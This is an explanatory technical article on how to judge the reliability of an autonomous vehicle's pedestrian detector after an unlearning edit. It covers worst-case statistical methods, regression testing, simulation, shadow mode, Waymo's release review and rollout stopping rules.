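In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) defends the RAND argument on similar grounds. A critic had objected that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, could cover 8.8 billion miles, the largest distance under discussion, in 14 years. Strigini replied that this would show whether a car already in mass use had proved safe, while Kalra and Paddock had asked whether to allow mass use. He accepts the objection that vehicles and traffic change, but thinks it useful to check whether a claim would hold under ideal conditions, because many claims fail even then.

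*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the same point about constant conditions. Mileage models with a constant failure rate may suit an unchanging vehicle in unchanging traffic, but the rate changes if the vehicle or traffic does. The paper also argues against basing safety decisions on an extrapolated trend. A maker whose last ten updates each reduced errors can't assume that the eleventh will, especially if that update is meant to delete data.

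### When does the old model's record count?

Starting again from zero after every edit seems wasteful, since the old detector's record surely says something about a slightly altered copy. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much. Their measure is the probability that a system fails when it is called on to act, which for the detector would be an encounter with a pedestrian. The assessor states two beliefs:

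- how confident they are that the old system's failure probability is below some value;
- how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the old one.

Many probability distributions fit these beliefs. The method uses the one that makes the new system look worst, so the assessor never has to claim more than they can justify.

In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Subtracting the 1% doubt about the old system from the 90% leaves at least 89% confidence that the new system also fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, there is an 11% chance that the new system fails on every demand. Its expected failure probability is then 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.111.

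This is too high to be useful, but passing tests lowers it quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass any. The table gives the worst-case expected failure probability after a series of tests with no failures.

| Tests passed by the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
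| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

After 1,000 tests, the assessor's initial confidence hardly matters. Passing more tests can't bring the figure below 0.001, because the assessor has claimed only that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is no worse. The worst case is still a new system that fails exactly once in 1,000 demands.

The assessor can get below this floor by assuming more about the old system. If they also give it a 50% chance of having no faults, 10,000 tests bring the figure down to 0.000037. That assumption may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but it isn't credible for a pedestrian detector.

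Evidence from the old system doesn't always reduce the testing the new one needs. Littlewood and colleagues started with a full probability distribution for the old system and 90% confidence that the new one was no worse. They needed 100,000 failure-free runs to support a failure probability of about 0.0001, while a standard calculation that ignores the old system needs 40,394 runs for the same claim at 99% confidence. The old evidence did help when they assumed complete confidence that the new system was no worse, and 100,000 runs then supported a claim that would otherwise have taken about 175,000.

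They also warn against treating the old system's record as if it belonged to the new one and then adding the new tests. This is optimistic even when the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, 100,000 failure-free runs give a worst-case figure of 0.000026, whereas this shortcut would give about 0.000009. The shortcut lets the new tests count as evidence that the new system is much better than the old one, which nobody has established.

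When engineers repair a model, they are trying to remove a fault, so there is some basis for believing that the new model is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious level of confidence in that belief for ordinary bug fixes. The belief is harder to defend for unlearning, because even a perfect edit will probably make the detector slightly worse at dusk.

The maker could make a weaker claim, for example that the edited detector fails at most 25% more often than the old one. The same calculation then works with 0.00125 in place of 0.001. A paired test could support this claim, but the maker would need fresh encounters for the failure-free tests to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

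The method also assumes that both systems face the same conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses changes in those conditions, again for automated vehicles. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant software updates, and they count a new decision threshold or further training of a classifier as significant.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

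Software companies keep regression suites, sets of tests they rerun after each change. For a driving system, the suite consists mostly of scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and it should include every failure found so far.

In conventional software, engineers can often skip part of the test suite after an edit. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that the classic methods analyse the source code to find every test that an edit could affect. After a weight edit, these methods would select every test that uses the network. For systems that combine several learned modules, the paper proposes running lightweight probes on an updated module and reserving resource-intensive tests for cases where the probe results are uncertain.

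Other recent work looks for the inputs most worth checking. *MetaSel* (2025) selects tests for fine-tuned networks, which are similar to edited ones. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compares selection methods when the test data differ from the training data. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews ways to choose tests for systems built with ROS, a widely used set of robot software.

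For a detector, running recorded frames through both models costs little, but paying people to label them is expensive. In a negative flip, the old model was right and the new one is wrong, so their outputs must differ. The maker can run both models on 10 million unlabelled frames and have people label only those on which the models disagree. If there are 2,000 such frames, labelling them will reveal every negative flip in the 10 million. It won't reveal errors that both models make, but the edit didn't cause those.

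This works because the maker checks every disagreement. If the maker tests only the scenarios most likely to cause trouble, it will find more faults per test, but it can't use the results in the 3/n rule because they won't be a fair sample of ordinary driving. It needs one set of scenarios chosen to find faults and another chosen at random to estimate how common they are.

### Simulation and its credibility

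Recorded frames are enough to compare two detectors until the point where one would have made its car brake later than the other. From then on, testers have to simulate what that car's camera would have seen.

Simulation can also test situations that are too dangerous or too rare to test on the road. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

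Salako and Muhammad point out that a simulated account of what would have happened depends on the simulation model and may not be definitive. They also cite an argument that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop, estimating how much risk remains and judging how faithful the simulation is.

A maker can check the simulator by recreating real drives in it and comparing the old detector's simulated results with its real ones. If the detector missed 2% of people on real roads at dusk but only 0.5% in the simulated versions, the simulated dusk is probably too easy, perhaps because dark coats stand out more than they should. The maker shouldn't then use it to clear the edited model, even if the daylight results agree, because the edit is most likely to have done damage at dusk. And if the simulated and real results match for the old model, they still may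 not match for the edited one, which may have become sensitive to a detail the simulator leaves out.

### Silent running

Before the edited detector controls any brakes, the maker can install it beside the old one in shadow mode, or silent running, where it processes the same camera images without acting on them. This amounts to a paired test on real roads, with the edited model already compiled for the car's computer.

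Its main advantage is the volume of data. A thousand cars, each driven for an hour a day, produce 108 million frames a day. If the two models disagree on one frame in 100,000, people have to review about 1,080 frames a day.

Silent running is weakest in the cases where the edit may have made the car more dangerous. Salako and Muhammad's account of how to judge a safety monitor explains why. If the car continues, the recording shows whether that was safe, but if it brakes, nobody can observe what would have happened without braking. In silent running, the old model controls the car. The recording therefore shows whether braking was necessary when only the new model would have braked, but when only the old model brakes, the maker has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

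The problem is less severe for a detector. A reviewer can usually see from the video whether a person was there, so only the consequences need to be simulated.

Silent running has practical limits too. The car's computer must have room for two models, and running both may slow them down, so the maker has to measure timing separately. The maker also needs a lawful basis for recording people on public roads. Without one, the recordings will soon become another forget set. The trial may also have to end before the dark evenings return, because the maker must erase the old model by a deadline.

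### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo decides whether a new version is ready. The review covers one exact configuration of hardware and software, much like a baseline, and applies twelve criteria:

| Area | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
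| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance; collision risk; blocking or delaying traffic; obeying road rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users; crashes with a high potential for injury |
| Handling of problems | Cautious severity ratings for bugs; risk management; safety monitoring in the field |

Several of these would be relevant to an edited detector. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares its software with a reference driver, such as a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the road. Waymo rates its software as better than, equal to or worse than the reference in each scenario, and requires a minimum score for each group of scenarios. A gain in one scenario could therefore hide a new failure in another from the same group, just as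 average accuracy hides negative flips.

For its collision-risk criterion, Waymo does compare releases, looking for regressions in predicted collisions against earlier versions and relating them to known engineering changes. A supplementary report tracks other measures from release to release to confirm that a change had the expected effect. An unlearning edit is expected to have no effect on driving, so any clear change in these measures, even an improvement, would need an explanation.

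According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo counts data from earlier configurations if they "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope", and accepts that its confidence in the prediction may vary with the kind of data used. This is a looser version of the judgement that Littlewood and colleagues express in numbers. Favarò and colleagues give no test for relevance, so Waymo's experts would have to decide whether a detector's old record still counts after an edit.

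The company sets its targets before each evaluation. The specialists responsible for each method report their results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has been enough to block a release. A separate team writes the safety case and checks the reasoning.

The paper contains no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) acknowledges in a summary that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. Without targets, an outsider can't tell how many new errors Waymo would tolerate in exchange for a better average. All three levels of approval are inside the company, so the process depends on people who have an interest in releasing the software.

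### Staged rollout and when to stop it

When Waymo's safety board approves a new version, it can also limit the operating conditions, introduce the version gradually across the fleet, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A mileage cap limits the harm from an error that every test missed. If an edit causes one extra serious crash per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles limits the expected number of extra serious crashes to 0.1.

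Releasing in stages also eases a dilemma that *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes. Only large-scale use can remove the remaining uncertainty about a driving system, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. The paper proposes combining validation and sound engineering with feedback after release and a strong safety culture. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that gives staged release a statistical basis, in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about a limited amount of future driving.

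A rollout protects people only if the maker notices problems in time, and crashes are too rare to serve as the main warning. Waymo's cars have had about 0.67 crashes with reported injuries per million miles. Over 5 million miles, a new version with that rate would have 3.4 such crashes on average, and one with double the rate would have 6.7. If the maker stops the rollout at the eighth crash, it will stop a version with the usual rate only about 2% of the time, but it will fail to stop one with double the rate nearly two-thirds of the time.

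Counting more frequent events gives a much earlier warning. Suppose the car's radar reveals 200 late pedestrian detections per million miles with the old model. In 50,000 miles, the maker would expect 10, or 20 if the edit had doubled the rate. A rule to stop at 17 would halt a model with an unchanged rate about 3% of the time and catch a doubled rate 78% of the time, after a hundredth of the distance. The maker still has to show that late detections are a good guide to crashes. Before the first car gets the update, it should also set the stopping rule and decide when it will check the count.

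The timing of the rollout matters as much as its size. After a summer release, the maker could extend the final stage into November, or keep the function restricted at dusk until there have been enough winter encounters. The maker also has to choose a fallback beforehand, in case the count reaches 17.
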